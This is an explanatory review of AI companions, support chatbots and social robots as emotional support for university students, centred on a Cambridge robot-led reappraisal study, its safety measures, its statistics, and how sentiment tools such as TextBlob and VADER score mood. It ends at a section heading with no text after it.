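# AI companions and social robots as emotional support for university students: safety and effectiveness

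## What these tools are and why universities are trying them

Social robots, support chatbots and AI companions are machines and programs that hold conversations with people. University students have begun talking to them about stress, low mood and loneliness. Some of these conversations happen in studies, where researchers build a robot or chatbot for students and test it, often in short sessions over days or weeks. Far more happen in private, on ChatGPT or a companion app. Most current tools run on a large language model (LLM), a type of AI that composes each reply instead of choosing from prewritten ones.

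A university that wants to offer such a tool, or to advise students about the ones they already use, needs to know how to tell whether a student's mood has changed and whether the tool caused the change. It also needs to know whether students are better or worse off for using the tool, and what must happen when a student is found to be in danger during a conversation. The answers for a robot in a laboratory may not hold for an app that plays the part of a friend, so it helps to distinguish the types of tool first.

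### Three families of tool

A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through speech, movement or touch. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) reviewed the randomised trials available by November 2018. It included humanoid and animal-shaped robots, even some that could do little more than move, but excluded chatbots and on-screen avatars because they have no physical body. The most common robots in the review were NAO, a humanoid, and PARO, a robotic harp seal. Researchers use the term "socially assistive robot" for one whose job is to help its user through interaction, such as coaching or calming.

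Some of the robots in those older trials followed a fixed programme. Staff controlled others, an arrangement that researchers call "Wizard of Oz". No robot in the 27 trials changed its words on its own in response to what a person had said. LLMs have removed that limit, so findings from the early trials may not apply even to newer robots.

A support chatbot is a text or voice program built to deliver mental-health exercises or supportive conversation. Woebot and Wysa are the usual examples. *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use AI-Based Mental Health Services* separates these chatbots from general-purpose AI because they are designed to provide structured help: lessons about symptoms, self-help exercises, mood tracking and pointers to further support when someone needs it. Universities have also tested newer chatbots, such as the LLM chatbot in *Supporting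 Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, a feasibility study with Swiss students.

Students can use such a program in fairly mundane ways. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) gave 38 students a chatbot for a week. They instructed an OpenAI model to act as a supportive, non-clinical coach that asked open questions and helped with goals, and they told the students that it was not a therapy service. In about a fifth of their messages, students took some initiative, such as deciding on a next step or starting work. They disclosed a feeling in only 3.3% of messages, although 26 of the 38 did so at least once.

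An AI companion is a conversational AI that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, usually with no clinical programme behind it. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, is a well-known example. *AI进入大学生社交圈* (刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026), a China Youth Daily article on AI in students' social lives, describes a student who confides in a role-play app character whose persona is a forensic psychology consultant and criminal profiler. She told it things she had never wanted to tell her friends. The definition depends on use, so ChatGPT also counts when a student treats it as a confidant, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

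Purpose, supervision and claims all differ. In a robot study, staff schedule the session, set up the machine and can usually step in. The makers of a support chatbot claim that it teaches skills or eases symptoms, which is a claim about health that a trial can test. Clinicians may have helped to write the exercises, but as a rule nobody reads along while the student types; Shah and colleagues did not intervene at any point in their week. A companion app's maker promises company and need not claim any effect on health at all. (Legislators draw lines of their own between these products.)

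Whether a tool has a physical body also matters. Shah and colleagues point to earlier work in which robots heightened people's sense of authority and of pressure to comply. The same advice may therefore influence people more when it comes from a robot than from a phone. That could make a robot more helpful or more harmful, and a chatbot trial cannot show which.

### The clinical and statistical terms

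Most of the exercises in these tools come from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. For example, a student might stumble over a question in a seminar and think, "Everyone now knows I don't belong here." A CBT therapist would help the student write the thought down, look for evidence for and against it, and arrive at a fairer version. The student might then test that version by speaking in the next seminar, which matters because avoiding seminars would leave the fear unchanged.

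Cognitive reappraisal is the part of this that is easiest to use in short sessions. It means reinterpreting a situation to change how one feels about it. For example, a student whose heart races before a presentation might see this as proof that they will fail, or as their body getting ready for effort. The second interpretation is easier to bear.

Researchers mostly measure symptoms with two short questionnaires, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-9 for depression. On both, people rate how often they have had certain problems over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The GAD-7 has seven items and a maximum score of 21, while the PHQ-9 has nine items and a maximum of 27. On the GAD-7, scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. On the PHQ-9, scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe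 depression. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for further assessment on both, but a clinician still has to confirm or reject the screening result. The ninth PHQ-9 item concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, so the answers may show that a participant is at risk, and researchers need a plan for responding before the study begins.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Students volunteer for a study when they feel bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway, sometimes because exams had ended. A randomised controlled trial accounts for this by randomly assigning people to a treatment or comparison group. Exams and natural recovery then affect both groups alike, so the difference between the groups estimates the treatment's effect.

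Much depends on what the comparison group gets. In a waitlist control, its members receive the treatment only after the study ends. This is cheap and seems fair, but a waitlist is easy to outperform. Students on it know they have received nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help. If a chatbot beats a waitlist, the result shows that using it was better than waiting, but does not show that it was better than a leaflet or a chat with a friend. Once the waitlisted students get the tool, there is also no comparison group for measuring longer-term effects.

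Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert results into effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The basic formula is:

d = (mean of the comparison group − mean of the treated group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose students with a chatbot finish with an average GAD-7 score of 9, students on the waitlist finish with an average of 11, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 5. Then d = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 61% chance of being less anxious than a randomly chosen student on the waitlist. If the chatbot had no effect, the chance would be 50%. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The variant g corrects for small samples.

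Robinson and colleagues cite digital programmes against anxiety and depression as a reason to think that robots might also help. These programmes had effect sizes of 0.80 in one case and between 0.49 and 1.14 in another. The hope is reasonable, but the programmes did not use robots, and the robot trials were small, with a median of 34 participants. A trial with 17 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if that effect is about one standard deviation or larger. None of the 27 robot trials concerned young adults, so in 2018 there was no controlled evidence on robots for university students.

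### How much distress, and how much help

*Student Mental Health Improving, but Slowly* (Whitford, 2026) reports that 34% of students in the 2025–26 Healthy Minds Study had symptoms of depression and 30% had symptoms of anxiety, based on the responses of 67,477 students at 107 American colleges and universities. A little under half of each group had severe symptoms. Both rates were slightly lower than the year before (37% and 32%) but well above those of 2015–16 (about 25% and 21%). One student in ten reported suicidal thoughts, little changed from 11%. A longer-term analysis of the same survey series found a rise in depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Finds Depression, Suicidal Ideation Among College Students Increased* (2026). The rise in symptoms was steepest among women, students from racial minorities and students under financial stress.

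American students wait about a week on average for campus counselling, although a common complaint is that services cannot keep up and students wait for weeks. In the Center for Collegiate Mental Health's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on counselling centres' records, students in 2024–25 waited an average of 5.9 calendar days for a first full assessment, and 83% had a first appointment of some kind within a week. Counselling directors surveyed by their professional association, AUCCCD (2025), reported an average wait of 8 days for a first therapy appointment in 2023–24, down from 9.2. However, the center measures only the time between when students book and an appointment they attend, so its figures leave out those who never ask for one or give up while trying to book.

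The shortage is clearer in how much help students get once they start counselling. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health found that the median client attended four appointments in the year, and that the most common number was one. Clinicians gave the end of term as a reason for closing 44% of cases, and recorded that the student had met the goals of treatment in 20%. A typical full-time counsellor at the average centre would see about 93 clients a year, but the figure ranged from 15 to 314 across centres. In earlier work, the Center linked heavier caseloads to fewer appointments, longer gaps between them and less improvement.

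Counselling services also reach only a minority of students. AUCCCD's directors reported that 11% of students at four-year institutions used the counselling service. That is a third of the share with symptoms of depression, though the difference is not all unmet need, because some distressed students see a therapist elsewhere and others want no treatment. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 17% of the students and recent graduates in a 2026 British survey by the research firm Cibyl knew of no support at their university. One respondent had tried twice to book counselling, found no space and received only links to a web page.

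In *Exploring the Use of Social Robots in Promoting University Students’ Mental Well-Being*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Rasouli notes that many students neither seek nor receive help, and proposes robots as an addition to human care. Rasouli surveyed 1,054 Waterloo students about anxiety in social situations. Public speaking was one of the situations that made them most anxious. From several kinds of agent, students most often chose an animal-like robot to help them with the situation they dreaded most. Rasouli then designed a robot coach for public-speaking anxiety with five mental health professionals, revised it after six students had tried it, and tested it with 50 more. These 50 students found it usable and competent, and their mood improved afterwards. Rasouli left it to later research to find out whether the robot would help students over many sessions.

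### How many students already use AI this way

Students are already using AI for emotional support without waiting for trial results. Estimates of how many do so range from 5% to 40%, and much of that variation comes from how the question is worded. The Healthy Minds Study found that 7% of American students use chatbots such as ChatGPT for counselling or emotional support. In Britain, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 15% of undergraduates used AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness, and that 8% used counselling or therapy provided by AI alone. Cibyl reported 33%, counting any AI tool that helped people manage their mental health, but only 18% of the same sample named a chatbot among the places they had turned to when struggling.

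The remaining differences between the surveys come from who answered. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) is based on 2,020 replies, from 9.1% of the students invited. The quarter who said yes are therefore just over 2% of those invited, and how the non-respondents would have answered is unknown. The 40% figure comes from *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which surveyed first-year applied psychology students, who are not a typical group. The same paper cites the lowest figure, 5% among 428 American students in early 2024. One-fifth of Cibyl's sample were graduates. Stephenson and Armstrong's numbers are the best guide to British undergraduates, since they polled 1,054 full-time students in December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the student population.

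Figures for "young people" cover more than university students. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers ages 12 to 21, and Gallup's study of AI companions, which Gault (2026) describes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, also mixes schoolchildren with students. The university surveys provide little information about robots or purpose-built support chatbots. As far as one can tell from their questions, they mostly measure use of ChatGPT and its rivals.

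Wonkhe says that students turn to machines when people are not available, and notes that 60% of Cibyl's respondents preferred counselling in person, against 19% who preferred it online. This explanation seems right but incomplete. In the Chinese survey of 1,078 young people, most of them university students, 53% valued an AI that was available at any hour. But 46% said that some things were too embarrassing to tell a friend, and 40% liked that the AI would not judge them. Only 16% said that they had no suitable friend to confide in. For many students, the absence of a person may therefore be part of the appeal, which shorter queues at the counselling centre would not change.

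Students in greater distress are more likely to use AI for their mental health. More than a third of the Bath respondents with very low wellbeing had done so. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* gives an overall rate of 18% among 675 students at two American institutions, with use about twice as likely among those with severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality. Nine people in Cibyl's survey described using AI to get through an acute crisis. These findings don't show that AI made anyone worse, since people in distress look for help wherever they can find it, but they do point to a problem for research. For good ethical reasons, Shah and colleagues admitted only students who scored below 15 on the PHQ-9. This excluded everyone with moderately severe or severe depression, who are among the students most likely to be using a chatbot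 already.

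## A five-session robot programme, step by step

In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation*, Laban, Wang and Gunes (2025) of the University of Cambridge had 21 students talk with a robot five times within two weeks, for about 17 minutes each time. The robot prompted students to practise cognitive reappraisal on their own troubles. Reappraisal takes effort, and people in poor mental health tend to fall back on less helpful habits, so the researchers hoped the robot's prompts would make it easier.

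The students were between 18 and 27 years old, and most were undergraduates. Some lived in a university hall, where the researchers advertised with posters and on Instagram. The others came from a university department and answered an email. Each group met the robot in a room in its own building, and students booked their own sessions. Shah and colleagues screened out students with high depression scores, but the Cambridge researchers report no screening. They also didn't use the GAD-7 or PHQ-9, so we can't tell how many of the 21 students were struggling and how many were just curious about the robot.

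### The robot and its software

The robot was a QTrobot, a child-like humanoid 90 cm tall with a screen for a face. It stood on a low table opposite a couch, roughly at the student's eye level. Its arms can gesture, but in this study it used its motors only to wave hello and goodbye.

The robot's software sent students' words to outside companies. Google's speech recognition service turned their speech into text, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, wrote the replies. Amazon's Polly service read each reply aloud while the mouth on the robot's screen moved in time.

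Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2023) had built VITA, the open-source system that connected these parts, and tested it as a workplace coach. In its full form, VITA also adapts to the person. After each answer, a learning program selects whether the robot should summarise, ask a follow-up question or request another story, and the program receives a higher reward when the person talks for longer and looks happier. Laban and colleagues switched this function off because they wanted to measure how long students talked and how happy they looked, and a robot trying to increase both would have spoiled the measurement.

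### One session from greeting to goodbye

Each session dealt with one part of PERMA, a positive psychology model that divides well-being into positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The sessions followed that order.

After a scripted greeting, the robot asked a scripted question about something good in that part of the student's life. The software passed the answer to GPT-3.5 with the instruction "Follow up on what I just shared with you", and the robot spoke the response. After the student replied, the software sent the answers to GPT-3.5 again, this time with an instruction to recognise the feelings in them and ask whether the student was ready for another question. The robot then repeated the sequence with a second positive question on the same topic.

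The robot then asked a scripted question about a difficulty in the same part of life. This time the software prompted GPT-3.5 to help the student reappraise the bad experience by seeing its positive aspects, to draw on the good things in the student's earlier answers, and to end with a question that encouraged reflection. The robot followed up once more on what the student said, then thanked them and wished them well in a scripted closing message.

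Suppose a student in the session on relationships describes a flatmate who cooked for her when she was ill, and later says she has made no friends on her course. The model's reply might be that her flatmate grew fond of her by seeing her every day, followed by a question about where she could see the same coursemates every week. She decides whether she believes this and what to do about it.

GPT-3.5 had instructions to find the bright side of a gloomy thought, whereas a CBT therapist would look for evidence for and against it. One student told the researchers that they had seen keeping busy as a bad thing because they did it out of loneliness and boredom. The robot called it a good thing, and the student was pleased to hear that. This reappraisal may have been fair, but the student was still lonely, and the model had no instructions to return to the loneliness. The same approach could give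 false comfort to a student whose bleak view is accurate.

GPT-3.5 could probably do the task it was given. Laban and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models wrote more empathetic and effective reappraisals than people did. But those experiments concerned the quality of the reappraisals, so they don't show that receiving them leads to a lasting change in how someone copes.

### Safety measures

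The study relied on protections already built into VITA. An OpenAI moderation service checked both the person's words and the model's replies for content such as self-harm or sexual material. Spitale and colleagues report that when the filter flagged something a person had said, the robot replied "I found your answer very inappropriate", announced that it would call the researcher and ended the session. This brings in a human quickly, but it also rebukes someone who has just mentioned self-harm. The Cambridge researchers do not say whether they kept that wording with students. The filter also slowed the robot's replies, a delay its developers thought was justified.

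VITA's developers had also done adversarial testing, feeding the system provocative statements to see how it responded. The two examples they print are about punching someone in the face and killing a cat, and neither involves a user in danger. The script was a further protection, because the model could only fill the gaps between fixed questions and had instructions for each gap.

Laban and colleagues also ran their own checks, simulating various scenarios and piloting the robot with the hall's well-being team. Five students and two well-being advisors each tried one session. All seven said the robot had successfully reappraised their negative statements, and the advisors said its technique was what they expected of a support robot in the halls. However, a pilot with seven cooperative people is unlikely to show how the robot behaves in a crisis.

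During the real sessions, the experimenter left the room to give students privacy. Afterwards, each student received contact details for the researchers and for support services. Spitale and colleagues had screened participants more cautiously in their earlier workplace study, turning away anyone who scored above 9 on the GAD-7 or PHQ-9, which excluded 8 of 25 volunteers. They advise others who use the system to consider whether their participants might be vulnerable. The student study does not report the number of adverse events or whether the filter ever stopped a session.

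### Better moods, but no build-up

The researchers gave students several questionnaires, some around every session and one only at the start and end of the programme. They estimated the changes with mixed-effects models, which are regressions for repeated measurements that give each student a separate baseline.

| What students reported | When | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, on a 12-item scale | Before and after each session | +0.59 after a session, no trend across sessions |
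| Sentiment of one word for how they felt | Before and after each session | +0.16 after a session, no trend across sessions |
| Help with understanding their emotions | After each session | +0.30 per session |
| Help with feeling in control of them | After each session | +0.24 per session |
| Hope | After each session | +0.06 per session |
| Acceptance, positive reappraisal, positive refocusing, putting into perspective | Before the first session and after the last | +0.12 to +0.15 per session |
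| Rumination, self-blame, catastrophising, blaming others | Before the first session and after the last | No significant change |

Mood rose by about 0.6 standard deviations of the pre-session scores, a noticeable improvement for 17 minutes. The most common one-word answers before a session were "tired", "apathetic", "excited" and "interested". Afterwards, "happy" was the most common, followed by words such as "motivated", "calm" and "proud". The sentiment figure comes from software that rates words from -1 to +1.

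However, students' overall mood was no better at the fifth session than at the first, which suggests that the lift wore off before the next visit. Laban and colleagues describe this result as showing that the lift stayed about the same size, but the model they report tested only whether overall mood rose or fell. It's therefore still unclear whether later sessions helped more or less than earlier ones.

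Between the first session and the fifth, students' ratings rose by about 1.2 points for understanding and 1 point for control. But students were rating how much the conversation had helped with each, not their own skill. They may have learned to make better use of the sessions, or warmed to the robot. Hope rose by only about a quarter of a point over the whole programme, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

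The coping questionnaire covers how people usually think after something bad has happened, so it comes closest to measuring a lasting change. Scores rose by around half a point on each of the four constructive habits, but there are two reasons to be careful with these increases. First, the researchers tested eight habits and mention no correction for doing so. With the simplest correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by eight, only putting things into perspective remains significant (p = 0.005). Second, the timing made improvement more likely, because students first filled in the questionnaire before they met the robot and did so again straight after a conversation that had lifted their mood and encouraged them to look on the bright side.

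Rumination means going over a problem again and again, and catastrophising means dwelling on how terrible it is. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that neither increased, and that self-blame and blaming others didn't either. That is fair, but a study of 21 students cannot rule out much. For rumination, the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly half a point to a rise of about a fifth of a point over the programme.

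Thirteen students agreed to an interview after the last session. Several said that the robot had made them think about things they usually avoided. One said that therapy dogs offer a distraction, while the robot also gave room to work on the problem. Another was surprised at how much it helped just to say things out loud, positive or negative. This last comment raises the possibility that much of the benefit came from talking, and that the reappraisal mattered less than the researchers hoped.

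### Why the talk grew darker

The researchers also analysed recordings of what students said and how they looked as they spoke. Answers lasted 43 seconds on average and grew by 3.3 seconds with each session. Students also used more adjectives as the programme went on, and their faces became more animated. These changes fit with people opening up as they get used to a robot.

Within a session, however, the emotional tone became less positive. The sentiment score of students' speech fell by about 0.01 with each answer, and facial valence (a computer's estimate of how positive an expression is, from -1 to +1) fell by 0.05. The fall in sentiment was slight, but faces went from mildly positive to roughly neutral. The same students still reported a better mood afterwards.

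The script is enough to explain why the students sounded gloomier towards the end. The robot asked about good things first and a difficulty last, and almost anyone answering in that order would do the same. Laban and colleagues suggest instead that effective reappraisal may involve letting negative feelings peak before relief comes. That would fit the student who felt better for having said things out loud, but to support it the researchers would need to show, for example, that the students whose talk darkened most also gained most in mood. They report no such comparison.

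The paper's conclusion also contradicts its results. It describes students as expressing themselves "more positively in terms of sentiment and facial valence" within each session, but both measures fell, and the discussion section correctly treats them as falling. The tables should take precedence over the conclusion. The improvement appeared only in the ratings students gave afterwards.

The claim that expression peaked at the key moments of reappraisal is also shaky, at least for the length of answers. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to answer length over the order of answers within a session, and they describe three rises and three dips as significant. By their own figures, only two of the rises and one of the dips meet the usual standard, and the other rise has a p-value of 0.655. The curve for adjectives is more convincing, with three clear rises. Even so, a question about a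 personal difficulty invites a longer and more descriptive answer than a brief follow-up does, whoever is asking.

### How much of this was the robot's doing

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the robot from that of a quiet quarter of an hour, a chance to talk or the expectation of feeling better. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that control groups are often impractical in long studies outside the laboratory, and that each student served as their own control. Comparing students with themselves removes stable differences between them, such as in general cheerfulness, but it can't replace a control group.

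Related work gives some reason to doubt that the reappraisal step was essential. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied people caring for a relative or friend, who talked ten times with Pepper, another humanoid robot. The caregivers reported better moods and less loneliness and stress. They also came to see their situation more positively and blamed others less. The study repeated an earlier experiment in which the robot's side of the conversation was scripted in advance. If people improve in much the same way without a language model to reinterpret their troubles, regular conversation with an attentive robot may account for much of the benefit. However, caregivers are not students, and nobody has compared the two programmes directly.

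Some sessions are also missing from the Cambridge analysis. With five sessions each, the 21 students should have had 105, but the results cover 94, and the researchers don't explain the difference. All 21 students completed the coping questionnaire at both the start and the end, so it seems nobody dropped out and the missing sessions were among the middle three. If so, about one in six of those sessions is missing. Absences caused by a broken microphone or a clash with a lecture would distort the averages very little. They would distort them more if students stayed away because the previous session upset them or because they felt too low to come.

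The researchers calculated in advance that 21 students would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized change over five sessions. However, that calculation was for a single outcome, and they tested 18 outcomes. Of all the results, the improvement in mood deserves the most confidence as a description of what happened, because it was large compared with its margin of error (0.40 to 0.78).

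### Loneliness and stress in the same 21 students

*What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed* (Laban, Chiang and Gunes, 2025), a second paper from the project, uses the data from the first study, so its results come from the same 21 students and the same conversations. It reports that loneliness fell by 0.15 points per session and stress by 0.06. The paper adds new outcomes but should not count as a second trial.

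The students answered the loneliness and stress questionnaires after the first and last sessions but not before the programme began, so the starting scores already include any effect of the first conversation. The loneliness questions covered the previous three days, which suits a two-week programme. The stress questions covered the previous month, so about half of the period covered by the final questionnaire was before the students had met the robot.

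Over the programme, loneliness fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and stress by about a quarter of a point. These figures are probably less precise than reported. Two rounds of questionnaires with 21 students produce 42 scores for each outcome, but the analysis lists 753 observations. Most likely the researchers attached the same scores to each of the many answers a student gave. Counting these copies as separate observations makes the results look more certain than they are. A rough recalculation from the published variances, with each student counted once, gives margins of error several times as wide. With those margins, the fall in loneliness would probably still be distinguishable from no change, while the fall in stress would be borderline.

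Laban and colleagues also used software to sort 560 of the students' answers into six groups by similarity of meaning, and another OpenAI model to label each group. Average loneliness was highest, at 5.32, for answers about building connections and memorable experiences. It was lowest, at 4.53, for answers about personal development, and almost as low for those about academic ambition. The researchers suggest that people who talk to a robot about friendship may be expressing a lack of it, and that a robot should therefore treat such talk as a possible sign of loneliness.

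This may well be true of some students, but the robot set the topic of every session, and the last session was about accomplishments. Loneliness was lower by then, so talk of ambition would coincide with lower loneliness scores even if lonely and contented students had answered every question alike. The researchers could check this by comparing students' answers to the same question within a single session.

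## How mood and sentiment are scored

The Cambridge students reported better moods after conversations in which, according to software, their words and facial expressions became less positive. These methods can disagree even when each works as intended, because they measure different things. A questionnaire records what students report about themselves, a sentiment program scores their vocabulary, and a facial analysis program estimates how their expressions would look to an observer.

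### Asking students how they feel

Laban and colleagues measured mood with the 12-item Immediate Mood Scaler (IMS-12). Each item is a pair of opposites, such as apathetic and motivated, hopeless and hopeful, or tense and relaxed. People mark where they are between the two at that moment on a seven-point scale. Seven pairs concern depression and five concern anxiety.

A higher score on the Immediate Mood Scaler (IMS) means a better mood in some studies and a worse mood in others, so readers need to check which way each study scores it. *Immediate Mood Scaler* (Nahum, Van Vleet and colleagues, 2017) reversed the total so that a higher score meant a worse mood, as on the PHQ-9. The Cambridge researchers treated higher scores as better, and so did *Brief Repeated Attention Training for Psychological Distress*, which used the original 22-item version.

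Nahum and colleagues developed the scale with 110 people, 75 of whom were in hospital for epilepsy monitoring. Scores on the 22-item version correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.59 and with the GAD-7 at 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The momentary scale and the symptom questionnaires are clearly related but not interchangeable.

To shorten the scale, the developers removed items that fitted the statistical pattern poorly, and then three items about energy. The 12-item version (IMS-12) ranks people almost exactly as the full scale does (a correlation of 0.97). But it has no item for "tired", the word the Cambridge students most often used to describe themselves before a session, so it largely can't show whether a session made them less tired.

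A scale of momentary mood should change when mood changes. The IMS-12 scored 0.65 for stability, where 1 means that people's scores never change relative to one another's, while the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scored 0.91. The 0.91 comes from only 17 people who repeated those questionnaires, all of them hospital patients. IMS-12 scores were steadier among people with severe depression (0.79) than among those with mild to moderate depression (0.42). If that holds for students, a short session might change the scores of the most depressed students less.

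Two other kinds of momentary scale are common. In the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), people rate ten positive and ten negative words from 1 to 5. Researchers total the two sets separately, so a student can score as both excited and nervous. The positive words favour energetic states such as "inspired" and "enthusiastic". They don't include "calm" or "relaxed", two of the students' most common words after a session, so the PANAS could miss much of the effect of a soothing conversation. Short anxiety scales favour calm states instead. The six-item form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory covers feeling calm, tense, upset, relaxed, content and worried, so it suits a breathing exercise but doesn't measure hope or pride.

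The GAD-7 and PHQ-9 cannot measure a change over 15 minutes because people rate their symptoms over the past two weeks. Suppose a student has worried uncontrollably on ten of the last fourteen days. On the GAD-7, that is "more than half the days", which scores 2. If she then has a comforting 15-minute talk with a robot and fills in the questionnaire again, the accurate answer is still 2, because she has still worried on ten of the last fourteen days.

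A student's GAD-7 score might fall straight after a session because people in a good mood remember the past more favourably. Nahum and colleagues cite research showing that mood at the time of recall affects which memories people report. Such a drop would therefore reflect the student's memory more than her symptoms. To measure only the period after a programme, researchers have to wait at least two weeks after the last session.

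Changing the time frame also changes the kind of answer people give. *Development of computer adaptive tests to assess the psychological status* describes Japanese questionnaires that used statements such as "I feel bored" to ask about either the present moment or the past week. People chose how well the statement applied to them at the moment, or how often it had been true over the week, from "none" to "always". The first version measures intensity and the second frequency, so researchers cannot measure change by subtracting the scores if they give one version before a session and the other afterwards.

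### How a word list turns speech into a number

For text, the Cambridge researchers used TextBlob, a free program that computes sentiment polarity from a list of words with fixed scores. According to *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, a walkthrough of the program's code, the list has 2,860 words, nearly all adjectives. De Smedt and Daelemans made the list, *en-sentiment.xml*, for an older program called Pattern. They scored each sense of a word separately from -1 to +1. TextBlob cannot tell which sense a speaker means, so it uses the average.

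| Word students used | Scores in the list | Score TextBlob uses |
|---|---|---|
| tired | -0.4 (low on energy), -0.4 (repeated too often) | -0.4 |
| anxious | -0.5 (worried), 0 (eager) | -0.25 |
| calm | 0.2 and 0.4 (both "not agitated") | 0.3 |
| thoughtful | 0.5 for four senses, 0 for one | 0.4 |
| proud | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| apathetic, hopeful | No entry | None |

To score a text, TextBlob looks up every word and averages the scores of those it finds:

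polarity = sum of the scores of known words ÷ number of known words

If a student types "tired and anxious" before a session, the polarity is (-0.4 - 0.25) ÷ 2 = -0.325. If she types "calm and proud" afterwards, it is (0.3 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.55, an improvement of 0.875. TextBlob skips words that have no entry, such as "and", because counting them as zeros would pull every average towards neutral. "Apathetic" has no entry either, so "tired, anxious and apathetic" also scores -0.325, although the student has added a complaint.

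A text with no known words gets a score of 0. This matters a great deal when the whole text is one word, as it was in the Cambridge questionnaire. Six of the answers before sessions were "apathetic" and four of the answers afterwards were "hopeful", and both words score 0. A student who went from "apathetic" to "hopeful" would therefore show no change, and one who went from "calm" to "hopeful" would appear to feel worse.

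In the Cambridge study, one-word sentiment rose by an average of 0.16 after a session, which is about the difference between the table's values for "tired" and "anxious". Few people would say that a student who arrived tired and left anxious was in a better mood. The average may still reflect real improvement, since many students moved to words like "happy" and "proud", but the size of the gain means little by itself.

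TextBlob handles negation crudely. When "not", "no", "never" or "n't" comes just before a known word, it multiplies that word's score by -0.5. "Not calm" becomes -0.15 and "not tired" becomes +0.2, which is reasonable. But it ignores the negation if a word of more than one letter that isn't in its word list comes in between, so "not at all calm" scores +0.3, the same as "calm". Adverbs such as "very" can strengthen or weaken the next word's score, and an exclamation mark raises the score of the word before it by a quarter.

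Some adjectives in the list have odd scores, such as "hazardous" at +0.6 and "terrific", which averages 0 because one of its senses is "causing extreme terror". De Smedt and Daelemans report 75% accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Reviewers use adjectives to judge films, but a student may describe a terrible week entirely in nouns and verbs, leaving few adjectives to score.

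Even the choice of program can change the result. In 2015, a Pattern user named punforgettable reported in *Is there a way to improve the existing sentiment analysis?* that TextBlob and Pattern returned different scores, although they seemed to share a word list. De Smedt replied that Pattern also has rules for negation, intensity and emoticons in addition to the list. A study should therefore report the program and version it used.

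### Other ways to score text

VADER (2014) is also a word list with rules, but Hutto and Gilbert designed it for social media. According to *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (2018), the list has more than 7,500 entries, including slang and emoticons. Each score is an average of human ratings, and vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* advises anyone who adds a word to have ten people rate it independently. The rules account for capital letters and punctuation, which helps with typed messages but does little for a transcript of speech.

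VADER also combines words differently. It adds up their ratings, which run from -4 to +4, and squeezes the sum s into the range from -1 to +1:

compound score = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

VADER gives a score of 0.72 to two words rated +2 and 0.90 to four such words, while TextBlob's average would be the same for both. People who talk for longer therefore tend to get more extreme VADER scores, even if their mix of words stays the same. The Cambridge students' answers grew longer from session to session, so VADER could have shown a trend in sentiment that came only from their length.

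LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to categories such as anxiety, anger, sadness or first-person pronouns. These categories separate kinds of distress that a single polarity score combines, although LIWC still counts "worried" in "not worried" as an anxiety word. The categories can also reflect things other than mood. The review *Mining social media data for biomedical signals and health-related behavior* (2020) mentions a study in which LIWC features of students' spoken self-introductions predicted their academic performance.

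*WorryWords* (Mohammad, 2024) is a much larger list that rates more than 44,450 English words for anxiety alone. Mohammad shows that these ratings can track changes in anxiety across a stream of text. For a robot meant to calm students before exams, they would be more relevant than ratings of general positivity.

An LLM can instead score a whole passage. In the sentence "I've stopped pretending that I'm fine," a word-list method would score little besides "fine," whereas an LLM can take into account that the student is admitting to a struggle and perhaps feels relieved to do so. Researchers can also ask it to rate something more specific, such as how hopeful the student is about the problem under discussion. However, the score depends on the wording of the instruction and on the model, which a company may replace halfway through a study. Researchers should fix the model version, publish the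 instruction and check a sample of scores against human ratings. It would also be wise to use a different model from the one that talks to the student, because a model that misinterprets an answer in conversation may well make the same mistake when scoring it.

Semantic projection falls between word lists and LLM ratings. A language model converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and researchers calculate where the text falls on a line between two opposite ideas, such as depressed and content. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) compares this method with VADER by correlating both with clinical measures of depression and anxiety. The comparison includes words people selected from a list and words, phrases and longer texts they wrote themselves. Sentiment programs need this kind of test before anyone uses them to assess students, because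 a program that scores paragraphs well may score single words badly.

### Does the text match the writer's mood?

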